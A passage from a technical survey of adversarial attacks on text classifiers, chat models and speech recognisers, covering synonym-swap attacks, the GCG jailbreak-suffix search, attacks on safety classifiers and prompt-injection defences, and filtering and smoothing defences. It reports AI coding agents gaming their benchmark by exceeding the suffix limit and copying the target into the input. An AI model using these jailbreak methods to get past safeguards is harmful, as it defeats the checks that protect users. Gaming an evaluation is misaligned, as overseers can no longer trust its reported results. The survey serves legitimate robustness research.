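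Their practical attack first tries paraphrases of whole sentences and keeps those that most raise the target's score. It then finds the five words whose embeddings have the largest gradients, tries combinations of replacements for them, keeps the best and repeats. The attack uses gradients only to choose which words to replace. It judges the replacements by running the classifier on the actual texts, which avoids the error in the "passable" example.

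Lei and colleagues compared three methods of searching for word changes that fool a convolutional network. They turned off sentence paraphrasing and allowed up to 20% of words to be changed. The table gives the success rate of each method.

| Dataset | Gradient estimate alone | Greedy, one word at a time | Gradient picks words, classifier scores texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake news | 12.8% | 28.4% | 45.4% |
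| Spam | 3.4% | 24.9% | 45.3% |
| Yelp reviews | 9.1% | 45.0% | 55.9% |

Lei and colleagues attribute the poor results of the gradient estimate to the distance between synonyms and to kinks in the network's activation functions. Their method's lead over greedy search may be partly due to their unusual choice to leave 5% dropout on while the network classified, because this random noise can hide the effect of a single swap more easily than the effect of five.

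### Optimising a distribution over tokens

Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers*, made text continuous for the duration of the search. Instead of choosing a token for each position, they gave every token in the vocabulary a probability and optimised the probabilities. The classifier receives a weighted average of embeddings:

e(π) = Σⱼ πⱼ e(j)

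If "fine" has probability 0.9 and "decent" 0.1, the vectors in the earlier table give (0.42, 0.19). This is the small step that no real word allows. The full objective is

minimise E[ margin loss + λ₁ · (−log P(text)) + λ₂ · (1 − BERTScore) ]

The margin loss is adapted from the one Carlini and Wagner used on images, and rewards any wrong label. P(text) is the probability that a language model assigns to the altered text, so the second term penalises unnatural wording. BERTScore compares the original and altered texts using token vectors that depend on context. It matches each original token with the most similar token in the altered text and averages the similarities, giving rare words more weight.

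The attack starts with most of the probability on the original tokens. At each of 100 steps, it draws ten random mixtures of tokens, averages the objective over them and uses the gradient to update the probabilities. The mixtures come from the same noisy softmax that Chen, Wang and colleagues later used for discrete audio tokens. Because a mixture isn't a text, the attack finishes by drawing actual token sequences until one fools the classifier or it has tried 100. The attack takes about 20 seconds per example.

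The next table sets out the main results. Yelp and IMDB are collections of customer and film reviews.

| Attack | Model | Dataset | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | BERT | AG News | 94.2% | 12.5% |
| TextFooler | BERT | Yelp | 97.0% | 6.6% |
| TextFooler | BERT | IMDB | 90.9% | 13.6% |
| Lei and colleagues | LSTM | Fake news | 93.3% | 16.5% |
| Lei and colleagues | LSTM | Spam | 99.7% | 31.1% |
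| Lei and colleagues | LSTM | Yelp | 96.4% | 30.0% |
| Guo and colleagues | BERT | AG News | 95.1% | 2.5% |
| Guo and colleagues | BERT | Yelp | 97.3% | 4.7% |
| Guo and colleagues | BERT | IMDB | 93.0% | 3.0% |

Guo and colleagues had white-box access, which TextFooler doesn't need, and each team used its own rules for acceptable changes. On Yelp, TextFooler reduced a different LSTM's accuracy to 2.1%, compared with 30.0% in the table. Looser rules would also lower accuracy, so the difference doesn't show that TextFooler's search is better.

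### Whether the altered texts keep their meaning

Some published successes are doubtful. In one of Guo and colleagues' examples, the model had to compare a rule on pesticide limits with the claim that there is "no" assigned limit. The attack replaced "no" with "varying", and the model's answer changed from contradiction to entailment. Since the new claim is that limits exist, the model's new answer may well be right.

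Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, examined TextFooler and an older attack that searches with a genetic algorithm. In one TextFooler example, a "riveting" film became "baffling" and a "romantic ride" became a "sappy motorbike". They proposed that an attack should state which of four constraints it meets:

- The text keeps its meaning.
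- It contains no new grammatical errors.
- It differs from the original by a limited number of characters.
- Readers don't suspect that anyone has altered it.

Morris and colleagues asked people whether the changes preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). TextFooler averaged 3.28 and the genetic attack 2.70, both below the minimum of 4 they had set. A grammar checker found that 50% of TextFooler's texts and 32% of the genetic attack's had more errors than the originals. Judges who saw single sentences could tell real from altered ones 69.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

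Jin and colleagues had reported much better ratings, with judges giving film-review sentences an average similarity of 0.91 out of 1. But Jin and colleagues had asked the judges whether the two sentences were similar, and Morris and colleagues argue that people may call sentences similar because most of the words are the same.

To see what stricter rules would cost, Morris and colleagues kept TextFooler's search and raised its thresholds until people generally agreed that the meaning survived. The minimum similarity between swapped words rose to 0.9 and between sentences to 0.98, and a grammar checker rejected new errors. The effect on attacks against BERT was large:

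| Dataset | Success rate, original rules | Success rate, strict rules |
|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| Film-review sentences | 86.6% | 10.6% |
| SNLI | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| MultiNLI | 95.1% | 14.8% |

Removing the word threshold had the largest effect, returning the success rate on Yelp to 74.6%, while removing the grammar checker raised it only to 5.8%. A better search made little difference by comparison. On film-review sentences, the genetic algorithm succeeded 12.0% of the time under strict rules and 95.0% under loose ones, compared with 10.6% and 91.1% for TextFooler's greedy search, but it needed more than 40 times as many queries. Most of the difference between published success rates could therefore come from the rules.

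BERT may still be vulnerable, because a similarity threshold of 0.98 also rejects some good paraphrases and the search considered only single-word swaps. Morris and colleagues add that some attackers don't need to meet every constraint. For example, people who download a pirated document may not care that someone altered it to get past a filter.

*How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023) reports a larger study, with 378 participants and nine attacks on sentiment classifiers. Participants gave the correct label to 88.78% of the original texts and 71.86% of the altered texts. They suspected that a computer had changed 60.3% of the altered texts.

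Participants labelled 85.9% of TextFooler's texts correctly, which wasn't significantly below the rate for the originals, but only 55.4% for BAE and CLARE, which is close to guessing. Evidently, a TextFooler swap can change a sentence's exact meaning while readers can still easily tell that the review is negative. BAE and CLARE both use a language model to propose words that fit a gap in the sentence, and "good" and "bad" fit "this was a ___ movie" equally well.

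Automatic measures can miss this failure. Guo and colleagues used a sentence encoder to compare altered Yelp texts with the originals, and found an average similarity of 0.90 for BAE and 0.74 for TextFooler. BAE was the more faithful attack by that measure, but Dyrmishi and colleagues found that people were far more likely to misread its texts. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different models and the second pooled three datasets, but it suggests that a high similarity score can't replace asking readers.

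Some flaws come from the task rather than the algorithms, because replacing single words without rearranging the sentence is a clumsy way to paraphrase, even for a person. *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021) had people choose the replacement words, and a grammar checker still found added errors in 34.7% of their texts, compared with 56.5% of TextFooler's.

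### Language models used as classifiers

Many services now classify text by putting a question to a general language model, which may return an answer without any probabilities. TextFooler can't rank words in that case. Formento, Foo and Ng (2025), in *Confidence Elicitation*, got around this by asking the model how sure it was. Their attack has four steps:

1. Ask the model for several guesses, and then for its confidence in each, on a five-point scale from "lowest" to "highest".
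2. Combine the guesses and confidence levels into a score for each category.
3. Choose up to five words at random and try synonyms for each, keeping a swap if it lowers the score of the correct category.
4. Stop when the model gives a wrong answer.

Formento and colleagues attacked Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B on film reviews, AG News and a set of yes-or-no reasoning questions. They reported higher success rates than SSPAttack, the best earlier method that uses only the model's final answer, with fewer queries and text closer to the original. Synonym swaps therefore still work on language models with billions of parameters. However, both models are small by current standards, and the team checked meaning with a sentence encoder, the kind of measure on which BAE scored so highly.

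Attacks can also target the confidence that a model states in its answers. *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (2025) adapts TextFooler to rank words by how much removing them changes this stated confidence. Such an attack could matter where people use the stated confidence to decide which answers to check.

Readers may not notice the swapped words. *Breaking the Reviewer* (2025) tested attacks on language models that review scientific papers. Annotators who knew about the attacks and read carefully located altered spellings with 96% accuracy, but they were less accurate at locating TextFooler's synonyms.

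Success rates from different papers may not be comparable even when the attacks follow the same rules. *Differential Robustness in Transformer Language Models* (2025) divides the number of successes by all test examples, including those the model gets wrong without an attack. If a model is 90% accurate, the highest possible rate is 90%. Researchers who attack only correctly classified texts can report 100% for the same result.

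### Training and certified defences

Adding attacked texts to the training data has given mixed results. Jin and colleagues raised BERT's accuracy under TextFooler from 11.5% to 18.7% on film-review sentences. Lei and colleagues raised their LSTM's accuracy under attack from 30.0% to 46.7% on Yelp. Morris and colleagues found no significant change in BERT's robustness, whether they trained on examples from TextFooler or from the stricter version.

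A failed attack also doesn't prove that a better search would fail. Certified defences aim to rule out that possibility. *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (2025) and *S-GBT* (2026) both define a set of texts in which each word either stays the same or changes to one of its k nearest neighbours within a fixed distance in embedding space. The defence must prove that the classifier gives the same answer for every text in the set. With eight neighbours per word, a 20-word sentence has 9²⁰, or about 10¹⁹, versions, so the proof has to bound the classifier's output over the whole set instead of testing each text.

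The set of allowed word swaps serves the same purpose as the norm bound in image attacks, but less well. Neighbours in embedding space aren't always synonyms, so certifying a classifier may require it to give the same label to texts that mean different things. The set also excludes paraphrases that reorder the sentence, though a reader might accept these more readily than swapped words.

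## Optimised token strings against large language models

A synonym attack on a text classifier has to keep the meaning for human readers, but someone trying to get a chat assistant to answer a forbidden request has no other readers to consider, because they write the prompt and receive the reply themselves. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) point out in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* that people don't check what goes into a language model, so making the attack invisible has little value. They propose limiting the attacker's computing budget instead of the size of the change. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) add in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* that prompt injection may need to be better hidden, because the text reaches the model through somebody else's emails or documents.

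Without a norm bound, the attacker can leave the request unchanged and add any string to it, usually at the end. The string may look like random word pieces and punctuation. Its only purpose is to make the model answer a request it would otherwise refuse.

### A loss for a chosen reply

An image classifier has a fixed list of labels to aim for, but many different replies would satisfy someone asking a forbidden question, and the attacker may know none of them in advance. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, target only the opening words, such as "Sure, here is" followed by a restatement of the request. For a request q, an added string s and a target opening t, the loss is

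L(s) = −log p(t | q, s) = −Σᵢ log p(tᵢ | q, s, t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁)

Attacks on encoder-decoder speech recognisers use the same loss, but with sound as the input instead of text. Suppose the model gives the three tokens of a short target probabilities of 0.02, 0.9 and 0.95. Their product is 0.0171, and the loss is 4.07. Raising the first probability to 0.5 reduces the loss to 0.85, while raising both of the others to 1 reduces it only to 3.91. The optimisation therefore mostly involves raising the probability of the first token, where the model would normally begin a refusal.

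Zou and colleagues target an opening that repeats the user's request as well as the first token, "Sure". If they targeted "Sure" alone, a string that told the model to forget the request and tell a joke would also succeed. The method relies on the model continuing as it began. Carlini and colleagues had seen that a model that started with an abusive phrase usually went on in the same way, with exceptions such as a reply in which the model swore at the user and then said it was joking.

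### Greedy coordinate gradient

Zou and colleagues named their search greedy coordinate gradient, or GCG. It changes one token at a time and runs as follows:

1. Start with a suffix of 20 arbitrary tokens after the request.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at each of the 20 positions, and use it to estimate how much every token in the vocabulary would lower the loss there. This is the first-order estimate from HotFlip, with the sign reversed because the attacker now wants a lower loss.
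3. For each position, keep the 256 tokens with the best estimates.
4. Build 512 candidate suffixes. Each one differs from the current suffix at one randomly chosen position, with a token drawn at random from that position's shortlist.
5. Run the model on every candidate, compute the exact loss, and make the best candidate the new suffix.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 for 500 steps.

With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, as in Meta's Llama 2, there are 640,000 possible single swaps. The attack uses the gradient to narrow these to 5,120, then tests a tenth of them, or 512. The exact test in step 5 protects the search from errors in the gradient estimate, but the loss can still rise, because the algorithm accepts the best of the 512 candidates even if it is worse than the current suffix.

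Each step of the attack takes 512 forward passes and one gradient computation, so 500 steps take 256,500 model evaluations. Jain and colleagues give a total of 513,000 for an attack optimised on two models together, which is twice this count. A step of projected gradient descent on an image needs only one gradient computation, and they note that one to five are enough to attack an image classifier. They estimate that the text attack takes five to six orders of magnitude more computation.

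The image attacker doesn't need to test hundreds of alternatives, because small steps keep the gradient's prediction fairly accurate. Each step also changes every pixel value at once. GCG changes one token per step, so in 500 steps it can revise each of its 20 positions 25 times on average.

### The results of 2023

Zou and colleagues built the AdvBench benchmark from 500 harmful strings and 500 harmful requests. They attacked two 7-billion-parameter chat models, Llama 2 and Vicuna, an open model fine-tuned from the first Llama. In the first and hardest test, the attack had to make the model output a given string exactly. In the second, it had to make the model give a reasonable attempt at answering one request. In the third, they optimised a single suffix on 25 requests and tried it on 100 new ones.

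For comparison, they ran AutoPrompt, an earlier method that picks one position at each step and tests replacements only there. They also ran the method that Guo and colleagues had used on text classifiers; it optimises a probability for every token.

| Method | Model | Exact string | One request | One suffix, 100 new requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | Vicuna | 88% | 99% | 98% |
| AutoPrompt | Vicuna | 25% | 95% | 98% |
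| Guo and colleagues | Vicuna | 0% | 4% | 6% |
| GCG | Llama 2 | 57% | 56% | 84% |
| AutoPrompt | Llama 2 | 3% | 45% | 35% |
| Guo and colleagues | Llama 2 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

GCG and AutoPrompt used the same number of forward passes, so GCG's higher success rate comes from spreading its candidate token substitutions over all positions. The gap was widest when the model had to produce an exact string, which averaged 16 tokens. On Vicuna, both methods could make the model start a forbidden answer, and only the exact-string test showed a clear difference between them.

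On Llama 2, the shared suffix did better on new requests than suffixes each optimised for a single request. This may be because the shared run could test each candidate on up to 25 requests, which takes more computation and favours strings that don't depend on the details of one prompt. Suffixes optimised on open models also worked on some commercial assistants.

### Images and text against the same language model

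A month before GCG appeared, automated attacks on chat models seemed weak. Carlini and colleagues tested Guo and colleagues' method and a stronger one called ARCA. The attacker could add up to 30 tokens to a conversation and had to make the model produce one to three tokens of abusive text. The chat software then inserted its own marker for the start of the assistant's turn, so the attacker never controlled the last tokens before the reply. On Vicuna, no attack succeeded more than 8% of the time.

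Carlini and colleagues then attacked vision-language models, which take images as input through an image encoder. Two of these, MiniGPT-4 and LLaVA, pass the encoder's output to Vicuna. Starting from a random image, they ran projected gradient descent on the pixels for up to 500 steps, with a bound too loose to restrict the changes. The attack produced the abusive text every time on both models and on a third model, LLaMA Adapter. LLaVA needed the smallest change, with an average L2 distortion of 0.86, compared with 2.51 to 3.91 for the others.

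This comparison between images and text is about as close as possible, because a version of the same language model produced the reply in both cases. However, LLaVA's developers had trained Vicuna further, and the image attacker could adjust thousands of pixel values while the text attacker had only 30 tokens.

The attacks on text may have failed because Vicuna's safety training made it robust, or because the searches missed strings that would have worked. ARCA's results were mixed evidence for the first explanation. With its tokens placed after the question, ARCA succeeded 61% of the time on the original LLaMA and 8% on Vicuna, but with the tokens placed before the question, it succeeded 2% of the time on LLaMA and 6% on Vicuna.

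To test the second explanation, Carlini and colleagues built test cases with known solutions. They took the opening words of a text, tried up to a million short token sequences in front of them, and recorded the word that GPT-2, a small early language model, produced next. When a sequence led to a very rare next word, they made that word the target. The attack then had to find any sequence that produced it. Brute force had already found at least one, so whenever the attack failed, its search had missed a solution that existed.

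ARCA solved 11.1% of the puzzles, and Guo and colleagues' method solved 3.1%. With ten times as many tokens, these rates rose to 30.6% and 9.5%. Carlini and colleagues concluded that the text attacks were too weak to measure robustness, and conjectured that a better attack would break safety-trained models.

GCG's results on Vicuna support this. Zou and colleagues used different targets, but when they ran both attacks on Vicuna, the method of Guo and colleagues succeeded on 4% of requests and GCG on 99%. The model was the same, so the difference came from the attacks. GCG succeeded less often on Llama 2, at 56%, but *TAO-Attack* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports 100% on that model for two later methods.

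Images aren't easier just because their values are continuous. An attacker with white-box access can also perturb a language model's embeddings directly, without keeping to vectors that match real tokens. Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction*, did this on three models under a fixed bound, using harmful requests from the HarmBench collection:

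| Model | One fast gradient sign step | Ten steps of projected gradient descent |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 12.6% | 35.6% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 24.5% | 72.1% |
| Llama 2 7B | 18.6% | 49.3% |

As with images, several small steps work much better than one. The success rates are well below the 100% that Carlini and colleagues reached by changing image pixels, but the pixel attack took up to 500 steps and had practically no limit on how much it could change each pixel.

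### Ranking and placing the tokens

Later work has changed nearly every part of GCG. Xu and colleagues object to the ranking in step 2 because its estimate depends on a swap's length as well as its direction, so a distant token can rank first even if the swap points partly the wrong way. They instead shortlist tokens by cosine similarity, which ignores length, and then sample from the shortlist, favouring larger predicted gains.

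The earlier example with the word "fine" shows the difference. The estimate scored "passable" at 2.2 and "decent" at 0.4, although "passable" would have moved the loss the wrong way. The cosine between the gradient and each swap is 0.76 for "passable" and 0.80 for "decent", so if the shortlist had room for only one word, the new rule would choose "decent", the better swap.

Xu and colleagues also changed the loss, because a model may produce the target opening and then refuse anyway. Their first stage minimises

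−log p(t | q, s) + α · log p(r | q, s, t)

where r is a refusal that the model gave earlier and α sets the weight of the second term. Minimising the sum makes the opening more likely and a refusal after it less likely. Once the opening appears, a second stage puts the model's current continuation in place of r, to push it away from answers that sound compliant but contain nothing harmful.

On AdvBench, this attack and an earlier variant, I-GCG, both reached a 100% success rate on Vicuna, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, compared with 98%, 54% and 92% for GCG. Tests on these older models can therefore no longer show which of the newer methods is better.

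The position of the added tokens also matters, but the better position depends on the model. In *Beyond Suffixes*, Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan (2026) optimised strings to go before or after 100 harmful requests, on five models with about 7 billion parameters. Strings in front worked better on Qwen2.5, with a success rate of 60% compared with 45%. Strings at the end worked better on the other four models, with the largest difference on Mistral (94% compared with 71%).

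They then moved each finished string to the other end of the prompt and counted a success if either placement worked. For strings optimised to go in front, this raised the success rate from 83% to 99% on Vicuna and by at most nine percentage points on the other models. Some of that gain comes from having two tries, but a defender who tests suffixes only at the end of a prompt will still underestimate the risk.

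Other variants change which results the search keeps. *Breadth Beats Depth* (2026) starts from a pool of suffixes from several independent runs, whereas GCG improves a single suffix. *TACS* (2026) changes step 5 so that, after a warm-up period, the attack does not always keep the candidate with the lowest current loss. Greedy selection can still be essential. In *Greedy Coordinate Diffusion* (2026), a method for producing readable attack text, replacing it with random selection reduced the rate of exact matches from 100% to 0%.

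### An AI agent that searches for better attacks

*Claudini* (2026) automated the design of these algorithms. The researchers gave an AI coding agent, Claude Opus 4.6, the code and results of 33 published methods and a program that scores new methods under a fixed computing budget. In each round, the agent read the earlier results, wrote and ran a new algorithm to search for attack strings, and used its score to plan the next one.

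The first target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open OpenAI model that reads a message and decides whether it breaks a safety policy. A 30-token suffix had to make the model skip its reasoning and declare a harmful request safe. The agent developed its methods on a single request, and the researchers tested them on 40 others:

| Method | Success rate on 40 new requests |
|---|---|
| TAO-Attack | 30% |
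| MAC, which adds momentum to GCG | 40% |
| I-GCG | 47.5% |
| Best method from the agent's first run | 75% |
| Best method from its second run | 80% |

Each request counts for 2.5 percentage points, so the five-point gap between the agent's two runs is only two requests and means little, but the gap between those runs and the published methods is large. TAO-Attack reached 30%, compared with 100% on the older chat models. Its cosine ranking was still useful as a component of the agent's first run, which combined it with momentum from MAC.

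In a second experiment, the agent had to find 15 input tokens that made a model output 10 randomly chosen tokens. A random target has no meaning for the agent to exploit, so the task tests only the search. The agent was limited to 10¹⁷ arithmetic operations. At the common estimate of two operations per parameter per token, that is enough for about 290,000 forward passes through a 7-billion-parameter model, or roughly 550 steps of GCG.

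As a baseline, the researchers tuned 25 published methods with Optuna, a program that adjusts an algorithm's settings automatically, running 100 trials on each. On new random targets, the best tuned method had an average loss of 2.45, and the agent's best method had 0.26. The comparison somewhat favours the agent because it moved between three models during development, while Optuna tuned on only one and may have fitted the settings too closely to that model.

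The agent's methods also worked on a task they had not been developed on. Meta-SecAlign-70B is a language model that Meta trained to ignore instructions hidden in the material it processes. The researchers planted a 20-token string in that material to make the model output one fixed word instead of following the user. The best agent-designed methods succeeded on all 50 test instructions, compared with 82% for the best tuned baseline. The algorithm carried over from the earlier task, but it still optimised a new string on Meta-SecAlign itself, with full access to the model's gradients.

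*Claudini* reports that none of the resulting algorithms was fundamentally new. Most of the progress came from combining and tuning published methods, and the few original ideas were mostly ways to replace some of the tokens when the search got stuck. The agent's best loss on its development targets was 0.12 with the library of earlier methods and 2.12 without it.

The best method in the random-token experiment belongs to the family of methods that did worst in 2023. Like the method of Guo and colleagues, it optimises a mixture of tokens at each position, and it gradually forces each mixture towards a single token. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, which the researchers also tried as an agent, independently produced the same idea. Continuous optimisation, the basis of image attacks, can therefore work on text if the search converts the mixtures back into real tokens well.

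Some of the agents' gains were not real progress. Near the end of one run, Claude began lengthening the suffix beyond the limit and starting each search from the previous best answer, which lowered the development loss but didn't help on new requests. Another agent, GPT-5.5, noticed that it could copy the random target into the input, a shortcut the researchers excluded from the main comparison.

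### Filtering out improbable text

GCG's strings look nothing like ordinary language, which makes them easy to detect. A perplexity filter uses a language model to measure how surprising a text is:

perplexity = exp( −(1/n) Σᵢ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) )

*Logit-Gap Steering* (2025) reports a median perplexity of 29,885 for GCG's suffixes. This is about as unpredictable as drawing each token at random from a list of 30,000 equally likely ones.

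Jain and colleagues set their filter's threshold at the highest perplexity of any plain AdvBench request. On five models, at most 1% of prompts with a GCG suffix passed the filter. A second version measured perplexity in windows of 10 tokens, so that a long normal passage couldn't mask a short strange one. It blocked every prompt with a GCG suffix. The first version also blocked about 6% of ordinary prompts and the second about 9%, which Jain and colleagues considered too many for a filter used on its own.

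An adaptive attacker can add perplexity to the loss:

(1 − α) · L_target + α · L_perplexity

With α at 0.1, GCG's strings almost always passed the simple filter, but only about 20% passed the windowed one, and the jailbreak became hardly more effective than the plain request. Shortening the string from 20 tokens to 10 helped the attack, which succeeded 52% of the time before filtering, but only 32% of the strings passed the windowed filter. Jain and colleagues contrast this with images, where they expect an optimiser to satisfy both goals easily.

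The difficulty again came partly from the search method. *AutoDAN* (2023) describes a gradient-based attack that produces readable suffixes with a perplexity of 12, well below the median of 126 for normal user prompts. A filter would have to block more than 90% of normal prompts to bring the attack's success rate below 60%. The fluent suffixes in *Logit-Gap Steering* have a median perplexity of 23. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), a report on Google's assistant, likewise found that a perplexity filter worked extremely well on unreadable strings and poorly on readable attacks.

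A perplexity filter can rate planted documents as less suspicious than real ones. *Beyond Explicit Refusals* (2026) tested such a filter on fluent adversarial passages in three collections, using a score on which 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. The filter scored 0.548 on general questions, 0.760 on questions that need several documents, and 0.197 on financial texts, where the real texts were harder to predict than the fakes. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) concludes that perplexity filtering may help alongside other defences but isn't practical alone.

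Checking the model's reply avoids this problem because the filter looks for harmful content rather than odd wording. In *Logit-Gap Steering*, using the safety classifier Llama Guard 3 to check the replies of 13 models reduced GCG's success rate from 64.7% to 8.5%, and that of the paper's own suffixes from 76.9% to 17.5%. Neither attack was optimised against the classifier. A safety classifier is also a language model, and *Claudini*'s results on GPT-OSS-Safeguard show that an attacker with access to its parameters can optimise against it, at least when the classifier's input is the attacker's own text.

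### Changing characters at random

GCG's strings are also fragile. In *SmoothLLM* (2023), changing a run of characters equal to 10% of the suffix, or inserting 10% more characters at random positions, reduced GCG's success rate to below 1%. The optimised string depends on exact tokens, and changing one letter can split a word into different tokens. Character changes therefore help the defender here, whereas in HotFlip the attacker used them to confuse a classifier.

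SmoothLLM makes several randomly altered copies of the prompt, collects the model's reply to each and takes a majority vote on whether the jailbreak worked. It then returns a reply that agrees with the majority. Voting strengthens the defence if the alterations usually disable the attack string, but weakens it if they usually don't. If the string has a 20% chance of surviving in each copy, the chance that it survives in more than half of ten copies is about 0.6%. If it has an 80% chance in each copy, that figure is about 97%.

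According to *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024), random character changes protect only moderately against attacks that rely on meaning, such as a fictional story, and also make the model worse at ordinary tasks. These attacks can survive the changes because a language model can read through typing errors.

An attacker who prefers token strings could use expectation over transformations, as for printed images and sound played in rooms, by averaging the loss over random character changes. With ten altered copies of each candidate, a GCG step would need 5,120 forward passes instead of 512. SmoothLLM's guarantee would not cover the resulting suffixes. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) explains that the guarantee assumes a suffix always fails once at least k of its characters have changed. The attacker would be searching for suffixes that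 can still work after that many changes.

### Training on perturbed embeddings

Adversarial training works well on images partly because attacks are cheap enough to run at every training step. GCG is far too slow for that. Developers can instead perturb the embeddings, or the vectors inside the network, where projected gradient descent works as it does on pixels. He, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, write the objective as

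minimise over θ: E[ ℓ(f(x), y) + λ · max ℓ(f(x; H′), y) ]

Here θ stands for the trainable parameters, y is the correct answer, and H′ ranges over all internal vectors within a distance ε of the real ones. The first term keeps the model accurate on normal text, and the second trains it on the worst perturbation the attack can find.

Even this takes a lot of computation, about two-thirds of which goes to eight steps of projected gradient descent. He et al. cut the total by an average of 29.6% on language models used as classifiers, with a moderate loss of robustness, by computing the perturbation on a smaller copy of the model and training only a tiny share of the parameters. Ciosek et al. instead saved time by predicting the gradient from a forward pass. On Qwen3, this produced over six times as many successful embedding attacks per second, although the share of attacks that succeeded fell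 from 12.6% to 6.8%.

Adversarial training on embeddings covers only changes within a small distance ε, but swapping one token for another often moves the embedding much further. A model may therefore resist every change within that distance and still fail against a string of real tokens, so its developers also have to test it with token attacks.

### Attacks designed for the defence

Tests of defences are often too easy. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) examined 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, most of which had near-zero attack success rates in their original tests. Those tests had used fixed lists of old attack prompts, or GCG with default settings and little computation. When Nasr and colleagues chose an attack to suit each defence and allowed it plenty of computation, most of the defences failed more than 90% of the time.

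Three of the 12 defences rely on prompting. Spotlighting marks which text the model should trust, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted material. Standard prompt injections succeeded against these two as little as 1% of the time, but a search in which a language model proposed and revised readable injections succeeded more than 95% of the time against both. RPO adds a prompt that its designers optimised to block jailbreaks. Nasr and colleagues got past it 98% of the time with reinforcement learning and 96% of the time with gradients. Three other defences train the model on examples of attacks, including Meta-SecAlign, on which *Claudini*'s algorithms later reached 100%.

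Nasr and colleagues used four kinds of attack: gradients, reinforcement learning, evolutionary search and a public competition with more than 500 people. They still consider gradient attacks on text unreliable and generally recommend the other three. People succeeded in every scenario of the competition. With images, however, simple programs such as projected gradient descent break defences far more effectively than any person could.

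*Claudini*'s results suggest that some of this unreliability came from the algorithms available at the time. But its attacks used the target model's gradients and aimed for a short reply fixed in advance. An attacker facing a commercial assistant cannot access its gradients, and must either search using only queries or optimise the string on another model.

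## Whether an attack built on one model works on another

Image attacks built on one model (the source) often transfer to another (the target), as Szegedy and colleagues found in the first experiments on adversarial examples. The usual explanation is that networks trained on similar data learn similar features, so a change that misleads one tends to mislead another. Attacks on audio and text have transferred much less consistently, although the same reasoning should apply to them.

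Whether an attack transfers depends largely on whether it has to produce a chosen output on the second model (targeted transfer) or just any mistake (untargeted transfer). In *Watch What You Pretrain For*, Olivier, Abdullah and Raj (2022) tested how a more specific target affects transfer between image classifiers. They altered CIFAR-10 pictures so that a network's top answers came in a chosen order, such as "car", "bird", "frog". When they specified only the first answer, the attack transferred more than 30% of the time. As they specified more answers, the rate fell towards 10%, which they treat as chance, although the attack still worked on the source network more than 95% of the time. A whole sentence is a far more specific target than a short ranking of categories.

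### Chosen sentences on speech recognisers

*A Modularized Approach* reports that in the largest early test, from *The Faults in our ASRs* (2020), more than 17,000 attack recordings built on one DeepSpeech model failed on nine other DeepSpeech models. *The Faults in our ASRs* also tried to make the task as easy as possible by aiming for the recogniser's own second or third choice of transcription, such as "Mary belittled a lamb" for "Mary had a little lamb", instead of a malicious command.

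Abdullah, Karlekar and colleagues (2022), in *Demystifying Limited Adversarial Transferability in Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, looked for the cause. They began with DeepSpeech, but the transfer rate stayed at 0% whichever component they removed or changed. They then built a much smaller recogniser, with about 250,000 parameters, that transcribed one-second recordings of the digits one to nine. They trained five copies in exactly the same way, built targeted attacks on each and tried them on the other four. Then they changed one part of the design at a time:

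| Change to the small recogniser | Targeted transfer rate |
|---|---|
| None | 42% |
| Learned layers replace the mel-frequency preprocessing | 60% |
| A convolutional layer replaces the recurrent network | 88% |
| One label per recording replaces a letter for each frame | 99% |
| 30 possible words instead of 9 | 19% |
| Four digits per recording instead of one | 4% |
| Images of digits instead of sound | 19% |

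If each digit transferred independently 42% of the time, all four would transfer about 3% of the time (0.42⁴), which is close to the four-digit result. For a 15-word sentence, the same calculation gives about two in a million.

Sound doesn't seem to be what prevents transfer, since attacks on images transferred less well through the same pipeline. The comparison is strange, though, because the researchers flattened each image into a single row of pixels and passed it through preprocessing designed for speech. The results from the small recogniser also don't fully explain those from DeepSpeech, where no single change improved transfer. Abdullah and colleagues attribute this to DeepSpeech's size and training data.

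*A Modularized Approach to Study the Security of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2021) attributes poor transfer more to the attack, arguing that the 17,000 recordings fitted their source model too closely. With a method intended to produce sturdier perturbations, five of ten commands transferred to other models at a moderate noise level.

Attacks also transfer more often when the target is less demanding. Olivier and colleagues trained five small speech recognisers and made attacks that aimed only to add the word "But" to the start of the correct transcript. These attacks transferred 18% of the time on average, compared with 0% for whole sentences in the earlier DeepSpeech tests. This result and the CIFAR-10 experiment support the idea that attacks with specific targets transfer badly in both sound and images.

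### The exception among self-supervised recognisers

Olivier and colleagues found that targeted attacks transfer between speech recognisers that have had self-supervised pretraining. These models first learn from unlabelled recordings by predicting hidden parts of the sound. Developers then fine-tune them on a smaller set of recordings with transcripts.

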